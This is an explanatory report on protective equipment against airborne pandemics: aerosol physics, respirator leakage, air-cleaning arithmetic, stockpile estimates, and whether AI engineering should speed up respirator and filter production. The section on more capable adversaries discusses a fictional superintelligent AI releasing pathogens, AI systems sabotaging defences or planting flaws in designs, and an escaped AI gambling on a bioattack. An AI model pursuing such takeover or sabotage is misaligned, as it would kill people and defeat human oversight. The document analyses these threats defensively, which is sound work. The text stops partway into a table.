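# Using AI engineering to scale up respirators, far-UVC lamps and air filtration against pandemics

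## How do respirators, ultraviolet lamps and filters stop an airborne disease?

Respirators, germicidal lamps and air filters are physical defences against airborne disease. A respirator cleans the air that one person breathes, while a lamp or filter unit treats the air of a whole room. They work without anyone knowing which pathogen is spreading, so pandemic planners call them pathogen-agnostic. With vaccines and most drugs, scientists have to identify the microbe first, and then usually need months or longer to make something against it. A severe pandemic would require far more respirators, lamps and filters than warehouses now hold, and one proposal for making up the shortfall is to use AI systems for the engineering.

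### From one person's lungs to another's

People give off aerosols, fluid particles small enough to float, whenever they breathe, and more of them when they sing or shout. *Airborne transmission of respiratory viruses* (Wang, Prather and colleagues, 2021) reports that normal breathing releases up to 7,200 aerosols per litre of exhaled air. Most measure under 5 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), and in people with influenza, aerosols of this size carry more than half of the viral genetic material.

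How long a particle floats depends largely on its size. In still air, a 100-micrometre particle released at a height of 1.5 metres reaches the floor in 5 seconds, a 5-micrometre particle in 33 minutes, and a 1-micrometre particle in more than 12 hours. These smaller particles accumulate in a badly ventilated room. Wang and colleagues describe a choir practice at which one singer with COVID-19 symptoms led to 53 cases among the 61 people present, although the singers had little face-to-face contact and took care to disinfect their hands.

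For most of the twentieth century, health authorities attributed the spread of respiratory infections almost entirely to contaminated surfaces and larger droplets that fall within a metre or two. The World Health Organization (WHO) acknowledged inhaled aerosols as a main route for COVID-19 only in April 2021, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) followed in May. In its *Global technical consultation report on proposed terminology for pathogens that transmit through the air* (2024), WHO dropped the size cut-off between droplets and aerosols. It now distinguishes inhalation, at short or long range, from "direct deposition", where particles land on someone's mouth, nose or eyes.

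Breathing is the hardest route of infection to block in rich countries, partly because they have already dealt with many of the others. Water treatment and sewers have nearly ended cholera there, and food, surfaces and skin are fairly easy to clean or cover. But people can't stop breathing for more than a few minutes, and their lungs expose a very large surface to whatever they inhale. Telling sick people to stay at home doesn't solve the problem either. Wang and colleagues report that about 20 to 45% of people with COVID-19 never developed symptoms, and these people went on breathing and talking around others.

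### The equipment

An N95 is a disposable respirator that US regulators have approved as filtering out at least 95% of test particles. Nearly the whole mask is filter. The main filtering layer is usually melt-blown media, a sheet of very fine plastic fibres whose electric charge helps catch particles.

An elastomeric respirator has a rubber or silicone facepiece and replaceable filters. The half-mask version covers the nose and mouth. Factory workers have long worn these respirators to protect against dust and fumes, but hospital staff wear them much less often. The wearer can clean and reuse the facepiece, and in most settings one set of filters lasts for months.

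In a powered respirator, or PAPR, a battery-driven fan pushes filtered air into a hood or facepiece. The fan supplies more air than the wearer needs, so air flows outward through any gaps. A loose hood therefore works without a tight seal, even over a beard.

Far-UVC is ultraviolet light of roughly 200 to 235 nanometres. Most of it today comes from krypton chloride gas-discharge lamps, which peak at 222 nanometres. Ultraviolet light damages a microbe's genetic material. Hospitals have used an older type of ultraviolet lamp, at 254 nanometres, for decades, but installers have to keep its beam away from people. Light at 222 nanometres does not get through the tear layer of the eye or the dead outer layer of skin, according to CDC's *Ventilation FAQs*, so a far-UVC lamp can shine into an occupied room. CDC still classes far-UVC as an emerging technology.

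A portable air cleaner is a fan and a filter in a box. The better ones use a HEPA filter, which catches at least 99.97% of particles 0.3 micrometres across, about the hardest size to stop.

### Protection factors, and what two masks do together

A respirator's protection factor is the concentration of particles outside it divided by the concentration inside. At a factor of 100, the wearer inhales 1% of the particles an unprotected person would.

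US workplace law, in eCFR's *Respiratory protection*, defines two versions of this number. A fit factor estimates it for one person wearing one particular respirator. An assigned protection factor is the level an employer can expect across a workforce, provided the employer trains workers, tests fit and maintains the respirators. Every half mask, whether N95 or elastomeric, has an assigned factor of 10, although elastomerics that fit well often have fit factors above 100.

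Leaks explain much of the gap. On its own, a filter that lets through 0.03% of particles would give a protection factor above 3,000. If 1% of each breath leaks in around the edge, the factor drops to about 97. Past a certain point, a better filter adds almost nothing, and protection depends mainly on the shape of the facepiece.

Masking the infected person too, which is called source control, filters what that person breathes out. If each person's mask lets through one particle in 100, one in 10,000 gets through both. If an unmasked worker would take in an infecting dose after four minutes near a very contagious colleague, and dose simply accumulates, the same dose would take about four weeks of continuous contact when both wear masks.

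That multiplication holds only if both masks fit and the infected person's mask filters exhaled air. Most elastomerics don't, because they have an exhalation valve, a one-way flap that lets breath out unfiltered. In *Total outward leakage of half-mask respirators and surgical masks used for source control*, Myers, Yang and colleagues (2023) mounted masks on a dummy head that breathed out salt particles, then compared the particle concentration in the surrounding chamber with that inside the mask. Outward leakage averaged about 70% for elastomerics with a valve, and 68% when a surgical mask covered the valve. N95s without a valve leaked least, and one 3M model leaked only 5 to 8% when held on by its straps alone.

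At 70% leakage, the infected person's mask reduces exposure by a factor of roughly 1.4. The pair together then reduces it by a factor of about 140 instead of 10,000, and the four weeks shrink to a little over nine hours.

CDC's *Advancements in Elastomeric Respirator Technology for Use as Source Control* describes approved half masks from Dentec Safety Specialists that have no valve, so the wearer breathes out through the same filter they breathe in through. For masks with a valve, which would otherwise release unfiltered breath, 3M sells a filter that fits over it. Powered respirators with loose hoods also let exhaled air escape unfiltered, around the edge of the hood.

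### Cleaning the air of a room

Engineers measure ventilation in air changes per hour. One air change is a volume of clean air equal to the volume of the room. It does not replace all the old air, because the two mix and some of the clean air leaves straight away.

The standard calculation treats the room as well mixed, with the same concentration C everywhere. An infected person adds E infectious particles per hour to a room of volume V, and the room loses a fraction of its particles at a rate λ per hour:

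dC/dt = E/V − λC

Once the infected person leaves, E is zero and the concentration decays exponentially from its starting value C₀:

C(t) = C₀·exp(−λt)

After one air change, 37% of the particles remain, which is why *Infection Control Today* uses the rule of thumb that a 63% reduction counts as one equivalent air change. The same formula gives the clearing times in CDC's *Guidelines for Environmental Infection Control in Health-Care Facilities* (2003), which state that removing 99% of particles takes 138 minutes at 2 air changes per hour and 23 minutes at 12.

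Like ventilation, filters and lamps lower the concentration of infectious particles, though they supply no fresh air. CDC (2023) groups them under "equivalent ventilation". The usual unit is equivalent air changes per hour (eACH), the rate of fresh-air supply that would remove infectious particles as fast as the device does. In a well-mixed room, these rates add up. In CDC's example, an exhaust of 80 cubic feet a minute gives a room of 1,200 cubic feet 4 air changes per hour, and a portable HEPA unit that cleans 120 cubic feet a minute adds 6, for a total of 10.

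If the infected person stays, the concentration climbs until removal balances emission, and then holds steady at

C = E/(λV)

If a person gives off 600 infectious particles an hour in a room of 50 cubic metres, the concentration settles at 6 particles per cubic metre with 2 air changes an hour, and at 1 with 12. Adding another 10 air changes an hour would cut the concentration by less than half, so the first few added to a stuffy room help the most.

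The sixfold figure leaves out other losses, such as particles settling on surfaces and virus dying in the air. Bansal, Kaouri and Woolley (2026), in *Extending indoor airborne infection risk modelling to 3D, with local surface deposition*, use values for the COVID-19 virus that put these two losses at about 1 per hour combined. With them included, λ rises from 3 to 13 and the cut is closer to fourfold.

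Masks fit into the same arithmetic. Write F₁ for the factor by which the infected person's mask cuts emission, F₂ for the protection factor of the other person's respirator, b for that person's breathing rate and t for the time they share the room. The inhaled dose in steady air is then

dose = E·b·t / (F₁·F₂·λ·V)

So a sixfold gain in protection from cleaner air multiplies the protection from masks. A good respirator gives much more than sixfold protection, but cleaner air also protects people who are eating, asleep or unwilling to wear one.

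Cutting the dose sixfold can cut the risk of infection by less than sixfold. In the Wells-Riley model, the usual way to turn dose into risk, the probability of infection is 1 − exp(−dose), with the dose in units scaled to infectiousness. Reducing the dose from 0.06 to 0.01 lowers the risk from about 6% to 1%, but reducing it from 3 to 0.5 lowers the risk only from 95% to 39%. Against a very contagious disease, moderate improvements to a room can therefore leave most of the risk in place, which is one reason to want respirators with high protection factors.

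Air in real rooms also doesn't mix perfectly, so CDC has building managers multiply the clearing time by a factor between 1 and 10. In its example room, with 4 air changes an hour, this raises the clearing time from 69 minutes to 5 hours and 45 minutes. Running the HEPA unit, which also stirs the air, reduces it to 1 hour and 24 minutes.

The bigger omission is close-range exposure. Exhaled breath is most concentrated near the mouth, and Wang and colleagues cite modelling in which short-range inhalation dominates at most distances within 2 metres. An air cleaner in the corner can do little about the breath of someone half a metre away, whereas a respirator works at any distance. Assuming that particles spread evenly from floor to ceiling also introduces error. Bansal and colleagues compared a simulator that makes this assumption with one that lets the concentration vary with height and removes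 settling particles only at surfaces. Switching to the second simulator raised the average predicted risk from 44% to 51% in a courtroom and from 78% to 85% in a care home. Errors of this size are tolerable in a planning tool, but they make rooms look safer than they are.

### When the pathogen comes from soil or dust

All of this assumes that the particles come from people. Some pathogens, such as Legionella, which causes Legionnaires' disease, live in soil, water, dust or rotting matter, and people inhale them when something disturbs the material. CDC's 2003 guidelines address this problem for hospitals. Biosecurity researchers worry about an extreme case, mirror bacteria. These are hypothetical bacteria whose molecules are mirror images of those in ordinary life, and they might both evade immune systems and persist outdoors.

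Source control does nothing here, because there is no infected person to mask. If two people wear factor-100 respirators, each is protected by a factor of only 100, because the two factors don't multiply. This extends the worker's four-minute exposure limit to less than seven hours, instead of four weeks. Keeping away from other people doesn't help either. Anyone who has to work outside would want a respirator with a considerably higher factor.

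Ventilation can increase exposure if the outdoor air carries the pathogen, because every air change brings more of it in. Leaving aside natural losses, the indoor concentration settles at a/(a + f) times the outdoor concentration, where a is the number of outdoor air changes per hour and f is the eACH from filters and lamps. With 2 outdoor air changes per hour and 10 eACH from filters, the indoor concentration is a sixth of the outdoor level, while with 12 outdoor air changes and no filters or lamps, it equals the outdoor level.

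Filtering the air on its way into a room can keep an airborne disease out. Hospitals already do this for patients with very weak immune systems, to keep out mould spores. The specifications that CDC reprints call for HEPA filters on the supply air, at least 12 air changes per hour, and enough pressure in the room that air leaks out rather than in.

### What "automated engineering" covers

Respirators, ultraviolet lamps and filters are manufactured products, and someone has to engineer both the products and the factories that make them. Automated engineering means AI systems doing the design, simulation, testing, production planning or machine operation that engineers and technicians do now.

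To develop an elastomeric half mask, engineers first draw the facepiece as a three-dimensional computer model and simulate how the rubber presses against faces of different shapes. They then design the steel mould, plan tests of the first samples and interpret any leaks. A production engineer decides which machines to use, how much silicone to order and where on the line to inspect the parts. Once the line is running, a technician sets the moulding press's temperature and pressure and adjusts them when bad parts appear. An AI system might take over one of these jobs or all of them. Drawing and simulation need only a computer, but running a press also requires sensors, machine controls and a person or robot to clear occasional jams.

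## Why direct AI engineering at protective hardware?

The argument for directing AI engineering at respirators, far-UVC lamps and air filters starts from the premise that AI is lowering the skill needed for a biological attack. Nobody can list every pathogen an attacker might use, so vaccines and drugs aimed at known ones will leave gaps. Physical barriers stop pathogens that nobody foresaw, and they are hard to use as weapons. So when AI systems can do engineering, some of their earliest work should be making these barriers plentiful. Several authors worked out parts of this argument between 2020 and 2025, mostly without considering AI systems as engineers, and the last step, about early AI work, is the weakest.

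### Less skill needed for an attack

Few of the people who could carry out a biological attack want to. Amodei (2026), who heads the AI company Anthropic, notes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the necessary training tends to go with a promising career, a stable personality and a lot to lose. He fears that AI will give the same ability to people who have the motive but lack the training. By mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested that its models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. In *Pandemic Preparation is AI Safety*, the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) compares AI help at the laboratory bench to fixing a washing machine with a tutor beside you instead of a manual.

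Evidence of intent is weaker. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) describes five cases, disclosed by Anthropic, in which users hid their countries while asking for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. Tabarrok points out that nobody knows whether these users meant to build weapons. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* stresses that successful biological attacks are extremely rare. Amodei concedes that most violent people may lack the patience for a project that takes months even with AI guidance, and he thinks attacks probably won't start as soon as they become feasible. The concern is that, across millions of users and several years, someone may succeed, and a single success could kill millions.

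Nobody can put a reliable probability on this, but the equipment would be worth having even if AI never helped an attacker. In an October 2025 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, the biosecurity grantmaker Andrew Snyder-Beattie cited a Center for Global Development estimate of about a 50% chance of another pandemic at least as bad as COVID-19 over 25 years.

### Threats missing from the list

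Moulange's *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions* draws on an analysis by the research organisation RAND to explain why biology favours attackers. A pathogen spreads by itself, while defenders have to make and distribute vaccines. Attacking also costs far less than defending. Attackers can keep trying, so defenders have to prevent every pandemic. An attacker can pick one pathogen, but defenders must prepare for more than 1,500 that infect people, plus any engineered ones. Defenders do have more money and can work openly.

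Vaccines and drugs prepared in advance suffer most from that long list of possible threats. Esvelt (2026) argues in *Why bioweapons are impossible to avoid* that medical defences which cope with natural evolution will fail against a competent attacker who can study them first. Screening the output of AI models has a similar weakness. Some models generate new proteins, and researchers cannot tell beforehand which ones are dangerous, according to an article in the national security publication Lawfare. A list of threats can also be incomplete. Few planners would have included mirror bacteria before a group of scientists published a warning about them in 2024.

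Even a vaccine that was certain to work could arrive after most people had caught the disease. Vaccine developers hope to get from a new pathogen to a vaccine in 100 days, but Snyder-Beattie points out that the omicron variant of COVID-19 infected about 80% of China's population within six weeks.

### What a barrier doesn't need to know

Every pathogen has to get into a body before it can do harm, and no bacterium or virus can pass through a wall. Snyder-Beattie imagines one person in a box, into which an attacker and a defender can each release whatever they like. The attacker probably wins. If there are instead ten people in ten connected boxes and the attacker infects the first, the defender may lose that person but can wall off the other nine. Snyder-Beattie thinks the world is more like the ten boxes, because people are spread out and it is hard to deliver anything physical to all of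 them.

A good respirator therefore makes the list of 1,500 pathogens much less important. If people already have respirators when an attack begins, the attacker also loses most of their head start. The defender would still spend far more than the attacker. The United States spent well over $1 billion on smallpox vaccine after the attacks of September 2001, and Snyder-Beattie puts the attacker's costs at between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of that. Respirators for a large country's critical workers (people who must leave home to keep food, water, power and health care running) would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, which a rich country can afford.

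Barriers also give attackers little help, which is unusual in this field. Shulman (2020), in *Envisioning a world immune to global catastrophic biological risks*, shows with a short sum why that matters. If a technology has a 60% chance of doing good worth x and a 40% chance of doing equal harm, its expected value is

0.6x − 0.4x = 0.2x

So four-fifths of the apparent benefit of x is gone. Research into specific pathogens runs this risk, because people who study how to stop an attack also learn how one might succeed. People who make masks and clean rooms don't need that knowledge. Shulman does note that better suits and buildings would make accidents rarer in illegal weapons laboratories, which might make such programmes more attractive. This could outweigh the benefit of fewer accidental releases and better protection against them. Even so, Shulman rates the risk of misuse as relatively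 low.

Shulman argues more broadly that cheap genetic sequencing, physical barriers, sterilisation and robotics could together let societies contain any new pandemic immediately. Biological risk would then be a temporary danger instead of a permanent one. Shulman also considers whether rich countries could live at something like biosafety level 4, the standard of the most secure laboratories, where workers wear sealed suits and filters clean the air. He guesses that some could with present technology, given years of warning and an effort on the scale of the Second World War, but that none would do it for a speculative threat. Advanced AI and robots could make societies so much richer that the protection becomes a minor expense, and could speed up production once a disaster has begun.

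### Defensive acceleration and the four pillars

Differential technology development means trying to develop technologies that reduce risk before the ones that increase it. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a more activist version in his 2023 essay "My techno-optimism". His version, defensive acceleration (d/acc), means deliberately speeding up technologies that protect people relative to those that help attackers. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, reads Buterin's proposal as a broad research programme on defensive technology that avoids centralised control. Some earlier writers had seen worldwide surveillance as the only answer to weapons that anybody could make. Wiblin and Harris's interview *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI* (2024) lists biodefence as one of four categories of defensive technology.

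Snyder-Beattie, who then ran the biosecurity programme at Open Philanthropy (a large grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving), turned the biological part into a plan with a deadline. The plan, called the "four pillars", consists of protective equipment, buildings in which people can safely take that equipment off, early detection, and medical countermeasures. The first three are meant to keep people alive and power stations running until medical countermeasures can end the catastrophe. The target was to have widespread protection from those three by the end of 2027, now about a year away, for less than $1 billion. Most of the world's critical workers would then be able to get an elastomeric respirator within 24 hours. The deadline was short partly because of the prospect of AI-assisted attacks.

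None of this shows that AI engineers are needed. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that supplying respirators isn't a hard technical problem, because somebody just has to make and deliver them. If so, money and organisation limit the supply, and an AI system that designs better masks may not help much.

The same interview also includes plenty of engineering work, though. Snyder-Beattie wanted to replace medical-grade silicone with a cheaper grade, try one central filter instead of two, and recruit people with moulding experience. One suggestion for mirror bacteria, against which a protection factor of 100 might not be enough, was to improvise a powered air supply from vacuum cleaners and filters. Engineers would have to test this before an emergency. An AI system could plausibly do much of this work, but whether this work is what limits supply depends on what happens inside the factories.

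### When a few months matter

The argument for steering AI in particular comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Its *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) accepts that markets will eventually produce most valuable AI applications. Deliberate effort can bring a particular application forward by perhaps a few weeks or months, or by years if the market neglects it. But when AI is improving quickly, a few months can determine whether a dangerous capability or the protection against it comes first.

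Suppose that a new kind of attack becomes feasible in 24 months and the matching protection is due in 27. Bringing the protection forward by four months closes the gap. A smaller speed-up still helps, because it shortens the period of exposure. If attacks come at a steady rate of r per year and protection arrives w years late, the probability of at least one attack in the gap is

P = 1 − exp(−r·w)

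At a rate of 2% a year, that is 5.8% for a three-year gap and 3.9% for a two-year gap.

Protective hardware helps only once people have it. A screening program can start working the day it is finished, but a new respirator design still needs moulds, silicone, approval and transport. A design finished only a month before the dangerous capability arrives would therefore achieve almost nothing.

Forethought describes four ways of speeding up an application, and each has a plausible counterpart for respirators:

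- Gather training data and build tests that score performance. This could mean leak measurements from many face shapes, stored with the drawings of the masks that produced them.
- Improve the scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks. A mask designer would need access to programs that simulate rubber pressing on skin.
- Persuade companies and governments to reserve computing power for the work.
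- Remove obstacles that have nothing to do with AI, such as a clumsy interface or a lack of willing users. For protective equipment, these would include slow approval and the absence of buyers.

The last item probably deserves more attention than the other three. Moulange complains that researchers publish AI tools "for pandemic preparedness" without checking whether vaccine developers want them or can get them to run. Moulange wants randomised trials that measure how much a tool helps defenders. One could run such a trial for masks by giving an AI assistant to half of the engineering teams and timing how long each team takes to produce a facepiece that passes a leak test.

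Forethought's biosecurity examples all concern information: screening to stop people from ordering dangerous genetic material, surveillance that spots outbreaks early, and contact-tracing apps that give each person tailored advice. They don't include respirators or air filters. A recent British project has a similar emphasis. *UK government launches AI Biosecurity Lab to tackle emerging biological threats* (Tech.eu, 2026) reports that the government, OpenAI and Anthropic are funding a new laboratory for AI-based biosecurity research. Its work will include detecting threats and developing vaccines, according to *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab* (Moon, 2026).

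Hardware may be missing because it suits AI badly. IFP expects AI to move fastest in fields with plenty of digital data, quick ways to check an answer and quick deployment, and respirators are clearly slow to deploy. People may also have overlooked hardware, which would be a reason to work on it. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) warns that ordinary commercial investment can far outweigh a deliberate push, and that later automation can make today's work trivially easy to repeat. It recommends areas that markets serve poorly and that AI will automate slowly. Pandemic respirators seem to fit, since few people buy them before a pandemic. Speeding up their production also needs no global agreement, unlike slowing down a dangerous technology. Later automation could still make today's work obsolete, which matters when deciding whether to buy equipment now or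 wait for better AI.

### Would a more capable adversary get round it?

The hardest test so far for pandemic defences comes from a fictional scenario, *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In one of its endings, a superintelligent AI kills almost everyone in mid-2030 by releasing a dozen quietly spreading pathogens in major cities and making them lethal only after nearly everybody has caught them.

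In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) objects that the scenario's leading AI gains godlike powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. He estimates that cleaner air could cut transmission fourfold, telling people within hours that they are infected could cut it threefold, and strengthening the immune system in the airways could cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would cut transmission 18-fold. An outbreak shrinks when each case infects fewer than one other person, so this would stop a disease in which each case would otherwise infect fewer than 18 people. Buterin thinks this is enough for any airborne disease that exists today, including measles. However, the factors are guesses, and a fourfold cut from cleaner air alone would stop only diseases in which each case would otherwise infect fewer than four people. Cleaning a room's air also does little for people standing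 face to face.

Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters into buildings by then. The defence wouldn't have to be perfect. An AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose, so a high chance that its attack would partly fail might deter it. Buterin attaches three conditions: the leading AI must not control local security forces, must not be able to hack every defence at once, and must not have persuaded people that defending themselves is pointless. He also admits that these biological defences don't cover mirror life or mosquito-sized drones.

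Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, concedes that a friendly AI and its company could foil any particular plan, bioweapons included, and that a real conflict would probably be messier than the scenario. But Kokotajlo expects power to be in too few hands by that point. If the friendly AI is even six months behind, the hostile one may think of a strategy nobody prepared for or sabotage the countermeasures. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, adds in the comments that the best AIs in the scenario all belong to one coalition, so the systems planning the attack would also produce the defences and could make them bad.

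Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI might advance, is more hopeful. He argues that rolling out physical infrastructure and taking over the world would both take years, so a six-month lead might not be decisive. Staff at an AI company could also ask human experts for the 50 most promising defences and compare their list with the AI's, and an obvious omission would look suspicious. Kokotajlo doubts that it would look suspicious enough for the company to act, since the public already tolerates AI companies doing much less for safety than they could. Buterin himself told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that if AI capability grows faster than exponentially, whoever is slightly ahead pulls further ahead, which is a problem for anyone relying on the second-strongest AI.

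Kokotajlo seems right about a world in which one hostile AI is far ahead of all others. Masks won't save people from an opponent that can also use drones, cyberattacks and political influence, and Snyder-Beattie lists combined attacks among the plan's main weaknesses. The objection applies much less to human attackers, whom Amodei worries about, or to weaker AIs. Snyder-Beattie imagines an AI that has escaped from a laboratory, isn't wildly superintelligent, and expects stronger rivals soon. It might gamble on a biological attack with a small chance of success. Even a better AI on the human side could respond too late to such an attack, because it has to get millions of objects made.

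The threat of sabotage is a reason to start early and with simple equipment. A rubber facepiece has no software to hack, and its owner can check it for leaks. Networked ventilation controls are riskier because they can be hacked and are harder to check. If later AI systems might plant flaws in their designs, it is safer to get the designs from earlier, weaker systems whose work engineers can still verify.

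### Software improves faster than factories expand

In *Biosecurity Strategy*, written for BlueDot Impact, which runs courses and funds projects in biosecurity, Scharfman and Strahle (2026) point out that physical defences don't scale by Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, while AI laboratory assistance might. A better model can reach all its users in a day, whereas a factory has to add machines one at a time to expand. Snyder-Beattie similarly observes that AI helps more with information-heavy work than with physical manufacturing.

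Even if AI is least useful for making things, the best argument for directing it at protective hardware is that what the hardware has to do hardly changes. A filter catches particles of a given size however the pathogen inside them was designed, so a respirator that works today should work against attackers in 2030. Reusable equipment also accumulates, so defenders need to make a large but finite number of items once, and don't have to build a new factory for each new AI model. Scharfman and Strahle call the problem highly tractable despite the difference in speed.

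The reply depends on the equipment existing before the attack. Amodei supports work on far-UVC and better protective equipment but thinks that "our expectations on the defensive side should be limited", because a pathogen spreads by itself while people have to organise a response across whole populations. Equipment largely avoids that problem only if it is already in homes and workplaces. IFP also favours speeding up far-UVC but expects deployment to be slow compared with the worst pandemics, so it wants companies that make genetic material to screen their orders and customers as well. It suggests that if tests of an unreleased AI model show new abilities that could help an attacker, governments could treat this as the signal to build up protective equipment. That might give factories a head start of some months, but only if they could expand that quickly.

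### Wastewater, vaccines or masks?

Tabarrok agrees that AI makes pandemic preparation more urgent, but would spend the money on measures other than respirators, lamps and filters. These include monitoring wastewater for pathogens, prediction markets, libraries of vaccines developed in advance, plans for trials that deliberately infect volunteers, a pandemic trust fund, and temporary partnerships like Operation Warp Speed, which hurried COVID-19 vaccines into use in the United States. Tabarrok doesn't trust politicians to plan ahead or to act quickly in a crisis, and so looks for measures that cost little and need little ongoing attention.

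Reusable respirators do well by that standard. Snyder-Beattie puts their shelf life at 20 years, and people can use them before anyone has identified the pathogen. Lamps and filters do less well because someone has to install them and maintain them year after year. Vaccine libraries have the weakness that Esvelt describes.

Wastewater monitoring is harder to rule out, because people won't wear masks against an outbreak they haven't heard of, and Snyder-Beattie's plan includes it for this reason. In 2025 Snyder-Beattie expected that by the end of the year, the monitoring project Open Philanthropy funds would be able to detect a new pathogen before it had infected about 1% of a population, and called that "quite late". AI is also well suited to information work such as finding an unfamiliar genetic sequence in sewage, so an AI company with a fixed amount of computing power to donate might reasonably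 start there. But monitoring alone would leave people warned and unprotected, so monitoring and protective hardware compete for money more than they replace each other.

### Factories that would work for anyone

A respirator has little offensive use, but an AI system that can design moulds, plan production and run machines has a great deal, because it could help to make drones as readily as masks. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, warns that combining AI with biological manufacturing increases the potential for harm as well as for cures. Shulman's point about low risk of misuse therefore applies to the masks and filters but not to the automated engineering that would produce them.

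Moulange cites two questions that Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, recommends asking before developing any technology: how long a rival nation would need to turn it into a weapon, and how long a well-funded terrorist group would need. The answers for a general-purpose factory AI are uncomfortable. But companies will build such systems anyway, for cars and phones, and an effort aimed at respirators would hardly change when they arrive. Forethought similarly expects applications at the edge of AI development to have very little effect on overall AI progress.

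The added risk depends on what the effort pays for. Leak-test data, open facepiece designs and tools for inspecting filter material would help almost nobody except mask makers. Robots that can run any production line would help attackers as well as defenders, and automating biological laboratories would be riskier still. A mask project can stay well away from laboratory automation, because moulding silicone requires neither microbes nor any knowledge of them.

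## How much equipment would be needed, and how much is stockpiled?

Estimates of how many reusable respirators the United States would need in a severe pandemic range from 16 million to 58 million. US stockpiles probably hold one to three million, including military gas masks. Manufacturers would have to make most of the rest, either beforehand or in the first weeks of the outbreak.

### RAND's worst case

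The lowest estimate comes from RAND's *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025), which works out what it would take to keep essential services running through a fast, lethal disease that spreads from person to person. It assumes a near-worst-case disease that kills everyone infected, and a near-best-case response in which the government acts on the first death, everyone except critical workers stays at home, and a vaccine reaches the whole population 130 days later. The aim is to keep more than half of the critical workers uninfected until then, a threshold that RAND admits is arbitrary.

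Without better equipment, that fails. RAND assumes that infections double every 3.43 days, an estimate for China's Hubei province just after the lockdown of Wuhan. Starting from one infection, half of the 16 million critical workers have caught the disease after

t = 3.43 × log₂(0.5 × 16,000,000) ≈ 79 days

This is at least 51 days before the vaccine arrives. The share of workers infected climbs from 1% to 50% in the last 19 days. Respirators that reached every worker on day 60 could still protect nearly all of them, but by day 80 half would already be infected.

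To find out how much protection workers need, RAND looks at a single room and uses essentially the dose formula given earlier. Suppose each infected person gives off r infectious particles an hour, there are n infected people per cubic metre, and a worker breathes b cubic metres an hour for t hours. To keep the worker's intake below the infectious dose x, the two masks and the air cleaning must together satisfy

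F₁·F₂·λ ≥ r·n·b·t / x

RAND sets r at 10,000, x at one particle and n·b·t at 10. That value of n·b·t covers an emergency responder who spends 100 hours with one infected person per 10 cubic metres, or a hospital worker who spends 1,000 hours with one per 100 cubic metres. The right-hand side is then 100,000 per hour. If both masks have a factor of 200, their combined factor is 200 × 200 = 40,000, and the room needs 100,000 / 40,000 = 2.5 eACH. RAND therefore recommends an elastomeric respirator with filtered exhalation for every critical worker and 2.5 eACH in every critical workplace.

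The estimate of 2.5 eACH depends heavily on how well the masks work. The inward protection factor of 200 comes from a laboratory study of people simulating work, but the outward factor rests on RAND's assumption that a mask without a valve would leak no more on the way out than on the way in. The best N95 that Myers and colleagues tested on their dummy head leaked about 5%, a factor of only 20. If elastomerics did no better, each room would need 25 eACH. With ordinary valved masks, which let out about 70%, it would need 350 eACH.

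Using an average also overstates how well the masks work, because everyone in a room breathes what the worst-fitting ones let out. If half of the masks had an outward factor of 2,000 and half had 20, the geometric mean, the average RAND starts from, would be 200. Yet the group would emit as much as if every mask had a factor of 40. This makes fit testing valuable, and RAND wants the government to buy enough equipment to test all 16 million workers within a week.

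Workers with the highest exposure would not be safe if their protection only just met the requirement. In the Wells-Riley model, a dose of one quantum infects 63% of people. Cutting that risk to 10% would take nine or ten times as much protection.

On the other hand, the modelled disease may be worse than any real one could be. RAND took its shedding rate, infectious dose and survival time in air from the extremes of three different known diseases, and isn't confident that one pathogen could combine them. If people shed a hundredth as many particles, two masks with protection factors of only 20 would be enough at 2.5 eACH. The respirator recommendation therefore seems more reliable than the exact numbers, but it applies only to diseases that spread between people. For a pathogen that persists outdoors, RAND instead considers sealed suits and shelters supplied with filtered air.

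For air cleaning, RAND assumes 100 square metres of floor space per worker and a 3-metre ceiling, which makes a total of 4.8 billion cubic metres. Providing 2.5 equivalent air changes per hour (eACH) would take 12 billion cubic metres of clean air an hour, or about 10 million home-made units, each a box fan with filters taped to it. The floor-space assumption is generous, and at 20 square metres per worker, 2 million units would be enough.

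### Who counts as a critical worker?

In 2007, a federal advisory council estimated that the United States had 17 million critical workers, 12 million of them in the most critical group. RAND adjusted both figures for growth in the labour force, and its estimate of 16 million critical workers is roughly the midpoint of the results. Other estimates are much higher. For example, government orders during COVID-19 classed about 55 million people as essential.

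In *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics*, Mulhall, Ozbek and colleagues show why the estimates differ. Their high estimate, 45 million, includes all essential workers in food, farming and health care, plus about 40% of all workers in other industries, other services and the armed forces. Their low estimate, 14 million, is for a society that closes restaurants and shops, delivers food to homes, and postpones all non-urgent health care.

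The estimates differ by 31 million workers, and two sectors account for 19 million of them. Closing restaurants and shops cuts food and farm workers from 11 million to 5.7 million, and keeping only a fifth of health workers cuts their number from 17 million to 3.3 million. The right estimate depends on what people would agree to go without, and for how long, so a better survey wouldn't settle the question. The low estimate may be realistic for three months, the period that ALLFED studies. After that, more factories would have to reopen to supply spare parts and chemicals, and their workers would need respirators too.

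### Counting what exists

Mulhall and colleagues use a Monte Carlo simulation to produce a range of estimates. The simulation draws a random value for each uncertain quantity from a plausible range, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. For demand, they assume that 25 to 82% of the 55 million essential workers are critical, that 70 to 100% of those critical workers need something better than an N95, and that each of these needs one or two respirators to allow for replacements.

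The supply estimate is the sum of elastomeric respirators, powered respirators and military masks from several places, with a range for each. The table gives the central estimates for the first three months of a pandemic, with 90% intervals.

| | Central estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
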